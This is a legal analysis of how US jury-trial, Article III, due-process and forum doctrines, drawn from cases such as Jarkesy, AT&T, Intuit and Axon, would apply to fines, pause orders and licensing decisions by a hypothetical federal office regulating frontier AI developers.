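Under ordinary preclusion rules, an earlier finding does not usually bind a later court if the earlier decision-maker applied a lighter burden of proof. Under FRONTIER, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" for an emergency order, so those rules would not stop a jury from reconsidering the danger. But the bill expressly bars the court from re-examining a final order. A court would then have to decide whether Congress can impose that bar when the government is seeking a punitive fine.

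### Who decides what the threshold means

A dispute over capability includes a question of law as well as a question of fact. The developer in the example says that its model writes good code but chooses experiments badly. A judge decides whether "automate AI research" in the statute covers a model like that, and the jury decides how well the model chooses experiments. If the office's reading of the statute bound the court, the developer could lose even if every juror accepted its account of the model.

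In *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a chiropractic practice sued over unwanted faxes. The FCC had decided that the law on junk faxes did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts thought they had to follow that decision. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that a district court in an enforcement suit must interpret the statute for itself, giving the agency's view appropriate respect, unless Congress has expressly barred it from doing so. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act contain such bars.

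In its first opinion in the AT&T case, in April 2025, the Fifth Circuit relied on its own earlier ruling that a carrier in a section 504 trial could dispute the facts behind an order but not its legal validity. That limit made the promised trial look inadequate. After *McLaughlin*, the FCC told the court that the earlier ruling no longer stood. The FCC was giving up an advantage in future trials, but its procedure was easier to defend if carriers could get a fuller trial. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Fifth Circuit Won't Rehear AT&T Fine Case*, the court then reissued its opinion without the three paragraphs on that point and still ruled for AT&T. The Supreme Court later confirmed, citing *McLaughlin*, that a company in a section 504 trial can contest the law as well as the facts.

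A developer sued for a fine can therefore argue that the office misread the threshold, unless the AI statute expressly bars that argument. The argument matters more for a phrase like "automate AI research" than for a figure like 10²⁶ operations, which leaves little to interpret.

### Two ways to write the offence

Even if a statute gave the developer a full *de novo* trial, the jury could have very little to decide, depending on what Congress makes illegal. Congress could fine a developer for training a model above the threshold, or for training after receiving a capability finding. The second is close to the violation in the example regime.

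| | "Trained a model above the threshold" | "Trained after receiving a capability finding" |
|---|---|---|
| What the jury decides | Whether the model crossed the threshold, and on how many days the developer trained it | Whether the developer received the finding, and on how many days it trained afterwards |
| Main evidence | Test results and expert witnesses | Delivery records and computer logs |
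| If the office was wrong about the model | The developer owes nothing | The developer may still owe the full fine |

The offence of training a model above the threshold fits easily within *AT&T*, because the jury decides the disputed fact. Its main drawback, apart from the difficulty of proof, is fair notice, since a developer might not know that a model has crossed the threshold until it has been trained and tested. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside FCC sanctions because the agency had not given broadcasters fair notice that brief nudity or a single swear word could break its rules. A developer could make a similar argument if it had to guess in advance what "automate AI research" meant.

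Making it an offence to train after a finding solves the notice problem. The offence is also much easier to prove, because the developer in the example admits that it kept training.

One objection is that Congress could avoid *Jarkesy* by rewording the offence. The SEC could find that a fund manager had lied to investors, order him to stop managing money and fine him for every day he continued, leaving the jury to decide only whether he had continued. In *Granfinanciera*, the Supreme Court refused to let Congress remove a jury by relabelling a claim, and in *AT&T* Roberts asked who ultimately decides the facts that lead to the duty to pay. A developer would say that its duty to pay depends on the model's capability, because the office could not have issued the finding if the model lacked that capability.

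The government would reply that the fine punishes only what the developer did after the warning. The SEC's penalty punished Jarkesy for past conduct, while the developer in the example could have avoided the fine by stopping. FTC orders have long worked similarly. Once an FTC order to stop a business practice becomes final, a company that breaches it faces civil penalties in a district court. In *United States v. J.B. Williams Co.* (1974), the Second Circuit held that the maker of an iron tonic was entitled to a jury on whether its advertisements had breached such an order, but not on whether the FTC should have issued it.

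But a company can have a court of appeals review an FTC order before the order becomes final. A developer would have a strong due process objection to an offence based on a finding that no court ever reviewed. Two criminal cases suggest where the limit might be. In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), meat dealers were convicted of selling beef above wartime price ceilings. Congress had let only a special court review the ceilings, and only if someone objected within 60 days, so the criminal court could not consider whether they were valid. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions because the dealers had had that earlier opportunity to challenge the ceilings. In *United States v. Mendoza-Lopez* (1987), the government prosecuted men for re-entering the country after deportation. The Supreme Court held that the government could not use the deportation to convict them, because flaws in their deportation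 hearing had effectively deprived them of any review by a court.

FRONTIER's final emergency orders are closer to *Yakus*, since a developer can challenge them in court. Its provisional orders, which a court generally cannot review, are closer to *Mendoza-Lopez*. Both precedents are criminal cases, and courts might require less review before a civil fine. But under FRONTIER, wilful violators can also face prison.

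Daily fines can also deter a developer from challenging a finding. If an appeal takes a year and the developer keeps training, a fine of $1 million a day reaches $365 million before any court rules. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), the Supreme Court struck down penalties in Minnesota's railway rate laws because they were so heavy that no railroad would dare to test the rates in court. Congress could avoid this problem by suspending the fines during a prompt challenge brought in good faith. But a developer could then keep training without being fined while it litigated, unless the office could enforce the order to stop in some other way.

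The FCC's statute contains a possible compromise. Before fining someone who holds no FCC licence and has not applied for one, the FCC usually has to send a citation and offer an interview, and it can fine the person only for repeating the same kind of conduct. The later jury trial still covers the whole case. An AI statute could likewise allow fines for training a model above the threshold *after* the developer receives a capability finding, with a *de novo* trial on both points. The developer would have fair notice and would owe nothing if the jury decided the office was wrong.

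This version also weakens the deterrent. A developer that thought it had an even chance of persuading a jury would expect to pay, on average, about $20 million of the $40 million fine, before legal costs. Congress could raise the daily maximum to compensate, but a developer would then have more reason to argue that the fine was too large for it to risk a trial.

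## Orders to pause or withdraw a model, without a fine

Suppose the office in the example regime drops the $40 million fine and keeps only the order to stop training. It could also restrict who may use the model, require better security, or make the developer withdraw a model already on sale. None of these orders takes money from the developer, which removes most of the argument for a jury. But in March 2026 the Fifth Circuit held that some orders of this kind still have to come from a court.

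### Why a pause order does not usually call for a jury

Orders to pause training or encrypt model weights count as equitable, like injunctions, because they control future conduct rather than punish past conduct. If the government sued in district court for a pause order alone, a judge would decide every disputed fact, including whether the model had crossed the threshold.

An order can be a punishment without involving money. In *Bonan*, the banking case from August 2026, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation wanted to fine a banker and bar him from the industry. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the Seventh Circuit treated the ban, like the fine, as "legal in nature". The agency won only because the public rights exception applied.

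A pause that ends when the developer fixes a security flaw looks remedial. If the office instead banned the developer from training any large model for ten years because the developer had concealed test results, the developer could cite *Bonan* and ask for a jury.

### The TurboTax case

Intuit sells TurboTax tax-preparation software. One version is free, but only for people with "simple tax returns", which most American taxpayers do not have. In 2022 the FTC alleged that Intuit's advertisements made people think all TurboTax products were free. The agency sued in a federal court in California and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case goes on. After the judge refused, the FTC dropped the suit and brought an in-house case, in which an ALJ and then three commissioners ruled against Intuit.

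The FTC barred Intuit for twenty years from advertising anything as free unless it met detailed conditions, but did not fine the company. The order covered every Intuit product, including its email marketing software.

The Fifth Circuit threw out the order in *Intuit v. Federal Trade Commission*. Judge Edith Jones (2026) began with Article III, which extends the judicial power to cases "in Law and Equity". She also quoted *Murray's Lessee*, the 1856 case about the customs collector, which describes private claims as those suited to a court of common law, equity or admiralty. In her view, the right to a life-tenured judge does not depend on whether a claim is legal or equitable, as the right to a jury does, so Intuit could insist on a court even though it had not asked for a jury.

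The court then compared the FTC's claim with the old claims of deceit, fraud and unfair competition. The FTC did not have to prove that Intuit meant to deceive anyone or that any customer lost money, but it did have to prove that Intuit made a misleading statement that mattered to customers. The court thought the claims had enough in common. The order's resemblance to an injunction also helped Intuit, though it would have helped the FTC under a test limited to claims at law, according to the law firm Sidley's *Fifth Circuit Holds U.S. FTC’s In-House Adjudication of Deceptive Advertising Claim Unconstitutional*.

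The FTC may continue the case in federal court. Jones expected that the agency might have to meet a higher standard of proof there and would have to explain why Intuit needs an order, since the company stopped running the advertisements years ago.

The government did not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. In a letter to the Speaker of the House on 9 June, the Justice Department (2026) wrote that the Fifth Circuit's analysis "largely tracks" *Jarkesy*, that the ruling covers only deceptive advertising, and that the FTC can still sue in court. It added that nobody in the case had fully developed the arguments about the difference between penalties and equitable remedies. The government can therefore still argue in a later case that *Jarkesy* does not apply to orders without a fine.

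### Is the Fifth Circuit right?

The FTC has issued such orders for more than a century. When Congress debated the FTC's founding statute in 1914, opponents objected that the agency would exercise judicial power. Supporters replied that the agency could order only prospective relief, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center, which sided with the FTC. Courts of appeals rejected constitutional attacks on FTC proceedings in 1920, 1927, 1928, 1936 and 1939. In *Crowell v. Benson* (1932), the Supreme Court cited an FTC case as a familiar example of an agency deciding matters of public right.

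Jones answered that the early appeals decisions never addressed whether the rights at stake were private or public. She also quoted the doubt in *Jarkesy* that long practice could turn a private right into a public one.

Most of those decisions are also weaker precedents because until 1938 the FTC had to ask a court of appeals to enforce its orders. The judges were therefore approving something closer to the FCC's non-binding fines than to the order against Intuit. *Ostler Candy Co. v. FTC* (1939) is a better precedent for the government because by then an FTC order became final unless the company appealed in time, and the Tenth Circuit still thought the chance of judicial review satisfied due process.

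The government can also cite *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937). The National Labor Relations Board had ordered a steel company to reinstate workers it had dismissed for union activity, with back pay. The Supreme Court held that the company had no right to a jury because no such proceeding existed at common law. The case shows that the Court has accepted binding agency orders to private companies when the underlying duty was new. *Intuit* does not contradict this, since it concerned a duty that did exist at common law.

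Other courts have mostly left orders without fines alone. Three companies that manage prescription drug benefits sued, partly on Article III grounds, to stop an in-house FTC case accusing them of inflating insulin prices. In February 2025 a federal judge in Missouri concluded that they would probably lose, according to Mondaq's *Pharmacy Benefit Managers Ask Appeals Panel To Send Case Against FTC*. The next month the Eighth Circuit refused to pause the FTC's case, according to Perlman's *8th Circ. Won't Pause FTC's Insulin Pricing Case* (2025). The Eighth Circuit heard argument on the appeal in November 2025. It may never rule, because the FTC and the Express Scripts group of companies have jointly asked it to put the appeal on hold, according to MLex's *Express Scripts, others ask US court to hold appeal over FTC authority* (2026).

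In *Ortega* (2025), even the Fifth Circuit left industry bans on two bank officers in place because banking regulation is a matter of public rights, according to the Constitutional Accountability Center.

The Congressional Research Service's September 2026 survey discusses only one appellate decision on an order without a fine, *Intuit*. The survey is selective, but it suggests that no other appeals court has yet squarely adopted or rejected the Fifth Circuit's reasoning. The Yale Journal on Regulation article on *AT&T* lists *Intuit* among the rulings that extend *Jarkesy* further than the Supreme Court has endorsed. *AT&T* was about fines, so it did not settle whether *Jarkesy* applies to orders without them.

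### The example pause order

No court has applied *Intuit* to an order about an AI model. The developer in the example regime would need an old claim that resembles the office's case, and its best candidate is public nuisance. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.* (1907), Georgia won the right to an injunction against smelters in Tennessee whose fumes were destroying Georgia's forests and crops. The developer would argue that the office, like Georgia, wants to stop a private company from endangering the public and should have to ask a judge.

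The government could answer with the distinction Jones drew in *Intuit* between claims the old courts made hard to win and claims they did not recognise at all. Georgia had to prove the fumes were doing serious damage. A model sitting on its developer's servers has damaged nothing, and no court of equity would have stopped someone from building a machine merely because it could do research. If the developer had to show that the old courts recognised a similar claim, it would probably lose.

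The wording of the statute could change that. If Congress let the office pause any model that poses an "unreasonable danger to the public", a judge could interpret those words using old nuisance cases, and the ban would be about as broad as the one on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A rule that pauses any model scoring above 80% on a named set of research tasks is much closer to a building code. The example regime's threshold is loosely worded, so the office's orders would be easier to defend if it first wrote a regulation listing the tests and the cutoff scores.

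FRONTIER's emergency orders are more exposed to legal challenge than a test-score rule because they depend on an imminent catastrophic risk, and courts of equity could likewise stop a threatened nuisance before anyone was hurt if the danger was clear enough. An order to correct false safety claims about a model would be the most exposed, because such claims are deceptive advertising.

A second precedent would help the government. In *Union Bridge Co. v. United States* (1907), the Supreme Court upheld the Secretary of War's order to alter a lawfully built bridge over the Allegheny River after he found that it obstructed boats. That is very close to an order to pause a model after a finding about its capabilities. But the Fifth Circuit thought that control of navigable rivers was akin to the traditional public rights, and training a model in a data centre has no such link.

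Congress might also weaken its case for in-house rulings by letting the office choose between its own hearings and federal court. Jones counted the FTC's power to sue over false advertising in federal court as evidence that such claims belong there. If the AI statute let the office seek the same pause order from a federal judge, a developer would argue that pause orders belong in court too.

### Could a developer bring its case in the Fifth Circuit?

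*Intuit* binds federal judges only within the Fifth Circuit, as the National Law Review points out. Intuit, which is headquartered in California, could appeal there because the FTC Act lets a company appeal wherever it does business or used the disputed practice. An AI statute that copied this clause would let nearly every large developer appeal there too.

Under FRONTIER, a challenge to a final emergency order would go to court in Washington, D.C. A district judge there rejected a similar objection to FTC proceedings in *Meta Platforms v. FTC* in 2024, shortly before the Supreme Court decided *Jarkesy*. The appeals court left that ruling in place in an unpublished decision. A developer could still cite *Intuit*, but the D.C. court would not have to follow it.

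If the statute did not specify a court, a developer would normally sue in a district court. The developer could choose the district where it has its headquarters or one where a substantial part of the events took place, which might be the district of a training site in Texas.

If the developer won on Article III grounds, the office would have to sue for an injunction. To stop the training quickly, it would need a preliminary injunction, as the FTC did in California. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must apply the traditional test when a federal agency asks for one, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. Under that test, the office would have to show that it was likely to win, that irreparable harm was likely without the order, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favoured it. Congress could set an easier test in the statute.

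### Refusing a licence and taking one away

Under a licensing law, a developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model, so the office can block the model by refusing permission. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), which concerned a university teacher whose one-year contract was not renewed, the Supreme Court held that due process protects property a person already has a legitimate claim to, not something he merely wants. A developer that has never held a licence to release a model usually has no such claim. It might have one if the statute says the office "shall" license every model below the threshold, and it could then demand a fair chance to show that its model qualifies.

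Even the Fifth Circuit might accept an agency's in-house refusal of a permit. Jones listed decisions about government permits among the familiar public rights cases. She also read *Thomas v. Union Carbide* as depending on the pesticide makers' consent.

Revoking a licence is harder. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), Georgia moved to suspend a clergyman's driving licence because he was uninsured when a child rode her bicycle into his car. State law gave him a hearing but did not let him argue that the accident was not his fault. The Supreme Court held that a licence can become essential to earning a living, and that the state had to consider fault before suspending his licence. By the same reasoning, a developer facing revocation should be able to contest the capability finding, not only whether the office followed its procedures.

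Under section 558 of title 5, the APA also requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to comply before it begins proceedings to revoke, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action. An AI office would probably invoke the safety exception often. None of this means that only a court may revoke a licence, and the Third Circuit accepted that the Labor Department could bar Sun Valley from the visa programme in-house.

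Models already on sale when a licensing law takes effect fall between these cases. The developer has no licence to lose, but it may have customers, revenue and data-centre contracts that depend on the model. Refusing its first application would have the same effect as revoking a licence. The developer would also argue that it had not consented to the office's procedures, since its only alternative was to close an existing business. Congress could reduce the risk by giving existing models a temporary licence and treating any later refusal as a revocation.

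### Orders issued before any hearing

Even if an agency has the authority to order a pause, the Fifth Amendment's Due Process Clause might require it to give the developer a hearing first.

The classic exception comes from *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908). City inspectors decided that 47 barrels of poultry in a warehouse were rotten and ordered the company to hand them over for destruction. When it refused, the city blocked deliveries to the warehouse. The company argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would stay in the same condition for three months in cold storage, leaving time for a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled for the city, holding that a legislature may let officials destroy dangerous food before a hearing if the owner can sue afterwards. In that suit, the inspectors' finding would not bind anyone, and they would have to justify the destruction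 by showing that the food was unfit to eat.

The Court rejected the company's cold-storage argument, which an AI developer would also make about a model that stays on its own servers. But an inspector who finds rotten meat is much less likely to be wrong than an office inferring from test scores whether a model can automate research. Modern courts weigh the risk of error along with the private and public interests at stake, so they would probably expect stronger safeguards than Chicago offered.

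The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 includes such safeguards. A federal inspector must order a coal mine to stop work at once if it creates an imminent danger to public health or safety, or is likely to cause significant and imminent environmental harm. The operator can ask the Interior Department to lift the order temporarily, and the department must answer within five days. If it refuses, the operator can go to court. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld these orders, citing the Chicago case.

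FRONTIER gives a developer much less. A ruling on a provisional order can take 30 days from the developer's request, with almost no court review in the meantime. The wait alone might be acceptable, since in *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988) the Court allowed up to 90 days between a suspended bank president's request for a hearing and the agency's decision. But a grand jury had already indicted him, which gave some independent assurance that the suspension was justified. A capability finding that depended on the office's own tests would not have been checked by anyone outside the government.

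A mistaken pause could cost more than the fine in the example regime. If idle computers cost the developer $2 million a day, a 45-day order would cost $90 million, though the developer could reduce the loss by using the machines for other work. The Chicago company could sue the officials for damages. A developer today would have trouble doing so, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over officials' policy judgments and over the careful execution of a statute. Congress could partly address this by promising compensation for pauses that turn out to be unjustified, although that might make officials reluctant to act in a real emergency.

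The office should also choose the least permanent order that removes the danger. A developer can resume a paused training run from its last saved copy. After a withdrawal, customers may switch to a competitor permanently. An order to delete the model's weights would be the hardest to defend without a prior hearing, because the office could have the developer lock a copy away instead.

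## Going to court before the agency rules: Axon v. FTC

A developer that thinks the Commerce office has no power to judge it would want a court to hear that objection before the agency's hearing, not years afterwards. Until 2023, most federal courts made people wait for the agency to finish. *Axon v. FTC* let them go to court first with objections to how an agency is set up, but not with disputes about matters such as what a model can do. The decision left open whether a court should halt the agency's case while it considers the objection, and appeals courts disagree.

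### The usual wait

Federal district courts can hear any civil case arising under the Constitution or federal law (28 U.S.C. § 1331). But Congress often requires a company to take a dispute with an agency through the agency itself and then to a court of appeals, as in the example regime. Courts usually infer from such a requirement that Congress meant to keep these disputes out of the district courts, even when the statute does not mention district courts.

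In *Thunder Basin Coal Co. v. Reich* (1994), a coal company refused to give union officials chosen by its workers access to the workplace, as a mine safety law apparently required. It sued in a district court instead of taking its objections to the mine safety commission, and it also complained that the agency could fine it before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court sent the company back to the commission. To decide whether a claim can escape the agency route, courts now ask three questions from that case:

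- Would keeping the claim out of district court rule out all meaningful review by a court?
- Is the claim "wholly collateral", meaning separate from the matters the agency is deciding?
- Does the claim fall outside the agency's expertise?

If the answer to all three is yes, courts presume that the claim can go to a district court.

A constitutional argument alone is not enough to get into district court before the agency rules. In *Elgin v. Department of the Treasury* (2012), the government dismissed a man for failing to register for the draft, and he argued that requiring only men to register was unconstitutional. He still had to go first to the board that reviews federal dismissals. The board might not have had the power to strike down the draft law, but the appeals court above it did, and could have given him his job back. In *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), an accounting firm did get into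 district court to argue that the board regulating auditors was too independent of the President, partly because some of that board's actions might never have reached an appeals court.

### Axon and Cochran

Axon Enterprise, which makes policing equipment, bought its closest competitor, and the FTC concluded that the purchase was an unfair method of competition. In January 2020, Axon sued in federal court and the FTC then filed its in-house complaint, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Axon argued that the FTC's ALJs had too much protection from dismissal and that the agency acted as "prosecutor, judge, and jury".

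Michelle Cochran, an accountant, made the same argument about the SEC's ALJs. The SEC had charged her in 2016 with leaving parts of audit checklists blank, though it had no evidence that the gaps had cost clients or investors money. She represented herself, and the ALJ fined her $22,500 and barred her from practising before the agency for at least five years. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Lucia v. SEC* that the SEC had appointed its ALJs improperly. The SEC ordered a fresh hearing before a new ALJ, and Cochran sued to stop it.

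District courts dismissed both suits, holding that Axon and Cochran had to go through the agencies first. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal of Axon's suit, while the full Fifth Circuit ruled for Cochran. In *Axon Enterprise, Inc. v. FTC* (2023), all nine Supreme Court justices agreed that both could sue in a district court.

Justice Kagan, writing for eight justices, reasoned that an appeals court could have remedied the injuries in *Thunder Basin* and *Elgin* by cancelling the fine or restoring the job with back pay. Axon and Cochran, however, objected to having to appear before an unlawful decision-maker at all. Kagan called this a "here-and-now injury", a phrase from an earlier case, and wrote that a "proceeding that has already happened cannot be undone". Axon would have had the same complaint even if it had won before the FTC. She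 compared its position to that of officials with immunity from trial, who lose that benefit if they can appeal only after the trial.

The other two questions were easier. The claims had nothing to do with auditing or mergers, and the FTC knows about competition policy but "nothing special about the separation of powers". The government argued that no objection aimed at a pending agency case could be separate from it. Kagan replied that the answer depends on the subject of the claim, not on whether a case is under way.

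She also limited the ruling to objections to an agency's structure or existence. It does not cover objections to a particular decision or to the ordinary procedures that lead up to it. The cost and disruption of a long agency case do not justify going to court early, as the Court had held in *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980). The Court decided only where Axon and Cochran could sue. The agencies dropped both cases later in 2023, before any court had ruled on the constitutional claims.

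Justice Thomas joined Kagan's opinion but doubted that Congress can let agencies decide disputes over private rights with only deferential review afterwards. For the country's first century, he wrote, a court that could review an agency's action decided the whole case for itself. He thought that fines affect the core private right to property, as does the FTC's demand that Axon transfer intellectual property to another company. Under his view, an Article III court would probably have to decide the whole case before a company could be ordered to hand over a model's weights, whatever the agency had found.

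Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but would have abandoned the three questions. Section 1331 gives district courts jurisdiction over all civil actions arising under federal law, and he thought only Congress could take any of it away, in express words. He noted in his opinion, which FindLaw reprints in full, that Cochran had spent more than four years in the courts finding out where she could sue. He added that more than 90% of SEC cases settle and that few people can afford to take a case as far as an appeals court. If his view prevailed, the example developer could bring more of its objections to court early.

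### Sorting the developer's objections

The table applies *Axon* to the example regime. No court has sorted objections to a capability finding, so every row is an inference.

| Developer's objection | Where it goes first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ALJ has too much protection from dismissal | District court | Same claim as in *Axon* |
| One body investigates, prosecutes and judges | District court | Same claim as in *Axon* |
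| The model did not cross the threshold | Agency | Congress gave the office this question |
| The office misread "automate AI research" | Agency | It concerns the office's own statute, as in *Thunder Basin* |
| The ALJ would not let the developer question the testers | Agency | Ordinary procedure |
| The office ordered the pause before any hearing | Probably the agency | The coal company made a similar complaint |
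| The fine requires a jury | Unsettled | The Court did not address it in *Axon* |
| Only a life-tenured judge may order a pause | Unsettled | The Court did not address it in *Axon* |

The top two objections are the easiest to bring early. The second will probably fail on the merits, because in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975) the Supreme Court let a state medical board both investigate a doctor and rule on his case. The first is available only if the person hearing the case has removal protection, and FRONTIER's hearing officers might have none.

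The developer cares most about the third objection, but it cannot make that objection structural by arguing that an office with such poor tests has no authority. That argument depends on the evidence about the tests, whereas Axon and Cochran would have had the same claims whatever the evidence showed.

Congress can make a developer wait to sue only if it creates an agency process in the statute. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Environmental Protection Agency ordered an Idaho couple to remove fill from a lot where they wanted to build a house, because it considered the land a wetland. The agency refused them a hearing while potential fines of up to $75,000 a day accumulated. The Supreme Court unanimously let them challenge the order in district court immediately.

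Even when an agency offers an internal appeal, section 704 of the APA generally lets a company take a final order straight to court unless a statute requires the appeal first, or the agency's rules require it and suspend the order in the meantime. To pause training immediately and keep the company from suing before the appeal, an office therefore needs a statute that makes the appeal mandatory. The example regime provides for a hearing and then review by a court of appeals, and a judge would probably read that as barring an early suit about the model.

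Whether a developer could go straight to court over a pause imposed without a hearing is a closer question than it appears in the table. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the government had stopped a man's disability benefits, and the Court let him sue before finishing the agency process because a later hearing could not fully make up for the lack of an earlier one. A developer whose computers sat idle during a pause could make the same argument. The government would respond that the coal company also objected to being fined before a hearing, and it still had to go through the agency first.

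### Jury and Article III objections

Neither Axon nor Cochran had asked for a jury, so the Court did not decide where a developer should raise a jury-trial objection. Two of the three questions favour the developer, because the jury right has nothing to do with whether a model can run experiments, and Commerce has no special knowledge of the Seventh Amendment. The question about meaningful review is harder for the developer, because an appeals court can cancel a fine that an agency had no power to impose.

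Jarkesy sued in 2014 to stop the SEC's case, but the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in 2015 that he had to go through the agency first. He won in 2022, when the Fifth Circuit threw out his fine. Although eight years had passed since he sued, the court could still remedy his injury.

*FCC v. AT&T* probably makes an early jury claim harder. Under its reasoning, a hearing without a jury causes no constitutional harm until its result binds the developer. The developer would answer that the harm begins at the hearing, because in the example regime the ALJ's findings become binding, subject only to deferential review.

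The Article III objection is closer to the claims in *Axon*. If only a life-tenured judge may decide the case, the developer should not be in front of an ALJ, whichever side wins. But the objection depends on the charge, since an office might be allowed to punish a developer for a missing notice but not for lying about test results. A judge could therefore treat it as a complaint about one case, while the claims in *Axon* challenged the agencies' authority over "all or a broad swath" of their work. A developer would do better to challenge the office's power to hear the whole class of cases than its power over one charge.

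Trial judges have considered such objections while agency cases were still pending. The federal judges who refused to stop the FTC's cases against Meta and the insulin-benefit companies both looked at the merits of Article III arguments. In November 2022, before *Axon*, a Texas judge halted a Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) case because the defendant was likely to have a jury right. The Fifth Circuit later overturned that order, but for a reason that does not apply to most agencies.

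### An express bar: *Burgess v. Whang*

The Texas case involved Cornelius Burgess, the former chief executive of Herring Bank. According to Bloomberg Law's *FDIC Wins Appeal Over Enforcement Action Against Bank Executive*, the FDIC had to send his case to a new ALJ after *Lucia*. She recommended the same penalties, and he sued before the agency's board could approve them.

In *Burgess v. Whang*, decided on 25 August 2025 according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Fifth Circuit held that the district judge had no power to stop the FDIC. It relied on 12 U.S.C. § 1818(i)(1), which bars courts from affecting the agency's notices and orders "by injunction or otherwise" except where the banking statute allows it. The bar applies even to constitutional claims, as the Yale Journal on Regulation explains. The justices in *Axon* disagreed about when courts may infer that Congress took away district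 courts' jurisdiction, but in banking Congress did so expressly. Justice Gorsuch had quoted this clause as a model of how to do it.

*Burgess* does not conflict with the FTC cases, because the FTC Act has no such clause. It also does not settle whether a jury objection counts as structural. A Fifth Circuit panel applied a similar bar to Moats. The federal credit union regulator wanted to ban him from the industry and make him pay $4 million in restitution and at least $1 million in penalties.

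The New Civil Liberties Alliance (2025) asked the full Fifth Circuit to rehear both cases. It argued that after *Jarkesy* the Seventh Amendment directly limits Congress's power to set up agency tribunals. If so, Congress should not be able to protect an unlawful tribunal from court review. But the bar in the banking law only delays court review. The bankers in *Ortega* and *Bonan* raised their jury objections in appeals courts after the agencies had ruled, and lost on the merits.

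A similar clause in an AI law would make a developer wait to raise even the objections that *Axon* allows in court before the agency rules. A clause that left no court to hear those objections would be risky, because the Supreme Court warned in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that denying any forum for a serious constitutional claim would itself raise a constitutional problem. Making developers wait would also be harder to defend for a pause order that takes effect immediately than for a fine that isn't due until the case ends. FRONTIER instead lets courts hear constitutional claims, even against provisional orders.

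A developer that cannot go to court until the agency rules must still raise its objection inside the agency, even though an ALJ cannot strike down a statute. Arnold & Porter's *From ALJs to Article III* (2025) describes a Sixth Circuit argument in which the judges asked whether a broker had preserved his *Jarkesy* objection before the SEC. If he had not, the court could rule against him without deciding the objection.

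### Why a lawsuit does not stop the hearing

An agency can continue its case while a district court considers a structural challenge. To stop it, a company needs a preliminary injunction, which requires showing likely success and irreparable harm, among other things. An agency seeking an injunction faces the same test. The Supreme Court set out the test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), where it let the Navy keep training with sonar despite possible harm to whales because realistic training was important to national defence. An office that had paused a dangerous model would cite *Winter* to argue that the public interest weighed against an injunction, although an order that only stopped an ALJ's hearing would put the public at less risk than one that lifted the pause.

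The main dispute is about harm and goes back to *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). Shareholders in the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wanted to undo a deal that sent most of the companies' profits to the Treasury. A federal housing agency had agreed to the deal, and the President could dismiss the agency's director only for cause. The Supreme Court held that this protection was unconstitutional but did not cancel the deal. Because the directors had held office lawfully, the shareholders had to show that the protection itself had harmed them. The Court gave two examples of how it could have done so. A court might have stopped the President from dismissing the director, or the President might have said publicly that he would dismiss the director if the law let him.

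**Leachco.** The Consumer Product Safety Commission brought an in-house case to force a recall of the Podster, a lounger for infants. Its maker, Leachco, sued in Oklahoma over the removal protections of the commissioners and the ALJ. In 2024 the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Oklahoma, upheld the trial judge's refusal to halt the case. The court said Leachco would not suffer "harm, let alone irreparable harm" from the proceeding even if its constitutional argument was right (quoted in Mintz's *Removal of Commissioners, ALJs Does Not Offend Separation of Powers*).

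According to the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, the judges relied on *Collins* because Leachco had not shown that the removal protections would change how the agency treated it. They considered *Axon* irrelevant because the Supreme Court did not discuss irreparable harm in that case. Colorado Lawyer's *Leachco, Inc. v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* adds that Leachco could not argue on appeal that the case would damage its reputation or finances because it had not argued this before the trial judge.

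Leachco (2024) asked the Supreme Court to take its case, arguing that an injury "impossible to remedy" after the hearing must be irreparable. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition* replied that the company had not shown any harm. The Court declined in January 2025.

Leachco's argument is strong. Kagan gave Axon early access to court because an appeals court could do nothing about the injury later, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "irreparable". The government answers that deciding which court can hear a claim is different from deciding whether to grant an extraordinary remedy. A court can also give a company relief short of an injunction, such as an early ruling that the removal protection is invalid.

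The Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, took the same approach in October 2024 in *YAPP USA Automotive Systems v. NLRB*. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which hears complaints about how employers treat unions and workers, had brought a case against YAPP, a maker of car fuel systems. The court refused to halt the case because YAPP had not shown that the removal protections had caused it any harm.

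The D.C. Circuit made a similar distinction the next month in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. It stopped FINRA, a private regulator of stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC could review the expulsion, because the firm would have gone out of business. But it let FINRA's hearing continue, because taking part in the hearing was not irreparable harm. An AI developer in Washington could use that distinction to argue for suspending the pause itself.

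### *SpaceX* and the split

The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in *SpaceX v. NLRB* on 19 August 2025. SpaceX, the pipeline operator Energy Transfer and Findhelp, which runs an online directory of social services, each faced a complaint of unfair labour practices. Each sued in a different federal court before the NLRB's hearing began and won a preliminary injunction. The Fifth Circuit (2025) upheld all three injunctions, concluding that the removal protections of both the board's members and its ALJs were probably unconstitutional.

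Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Keeps Labor Board Case Frozen With Fifth Circuit Win* reports the Fifth Circuit's view that having to appear before an unconstitutionally structured agency is itself an irreparable injury. There is a good argument that *Collins* is different. The shareholders there wanted to reverse a past agency action, and by the time the Supreme Court ruled they had no live claim for prospective relief. The employers in *SpaceX* wanted to avoid an upcoming hearing.

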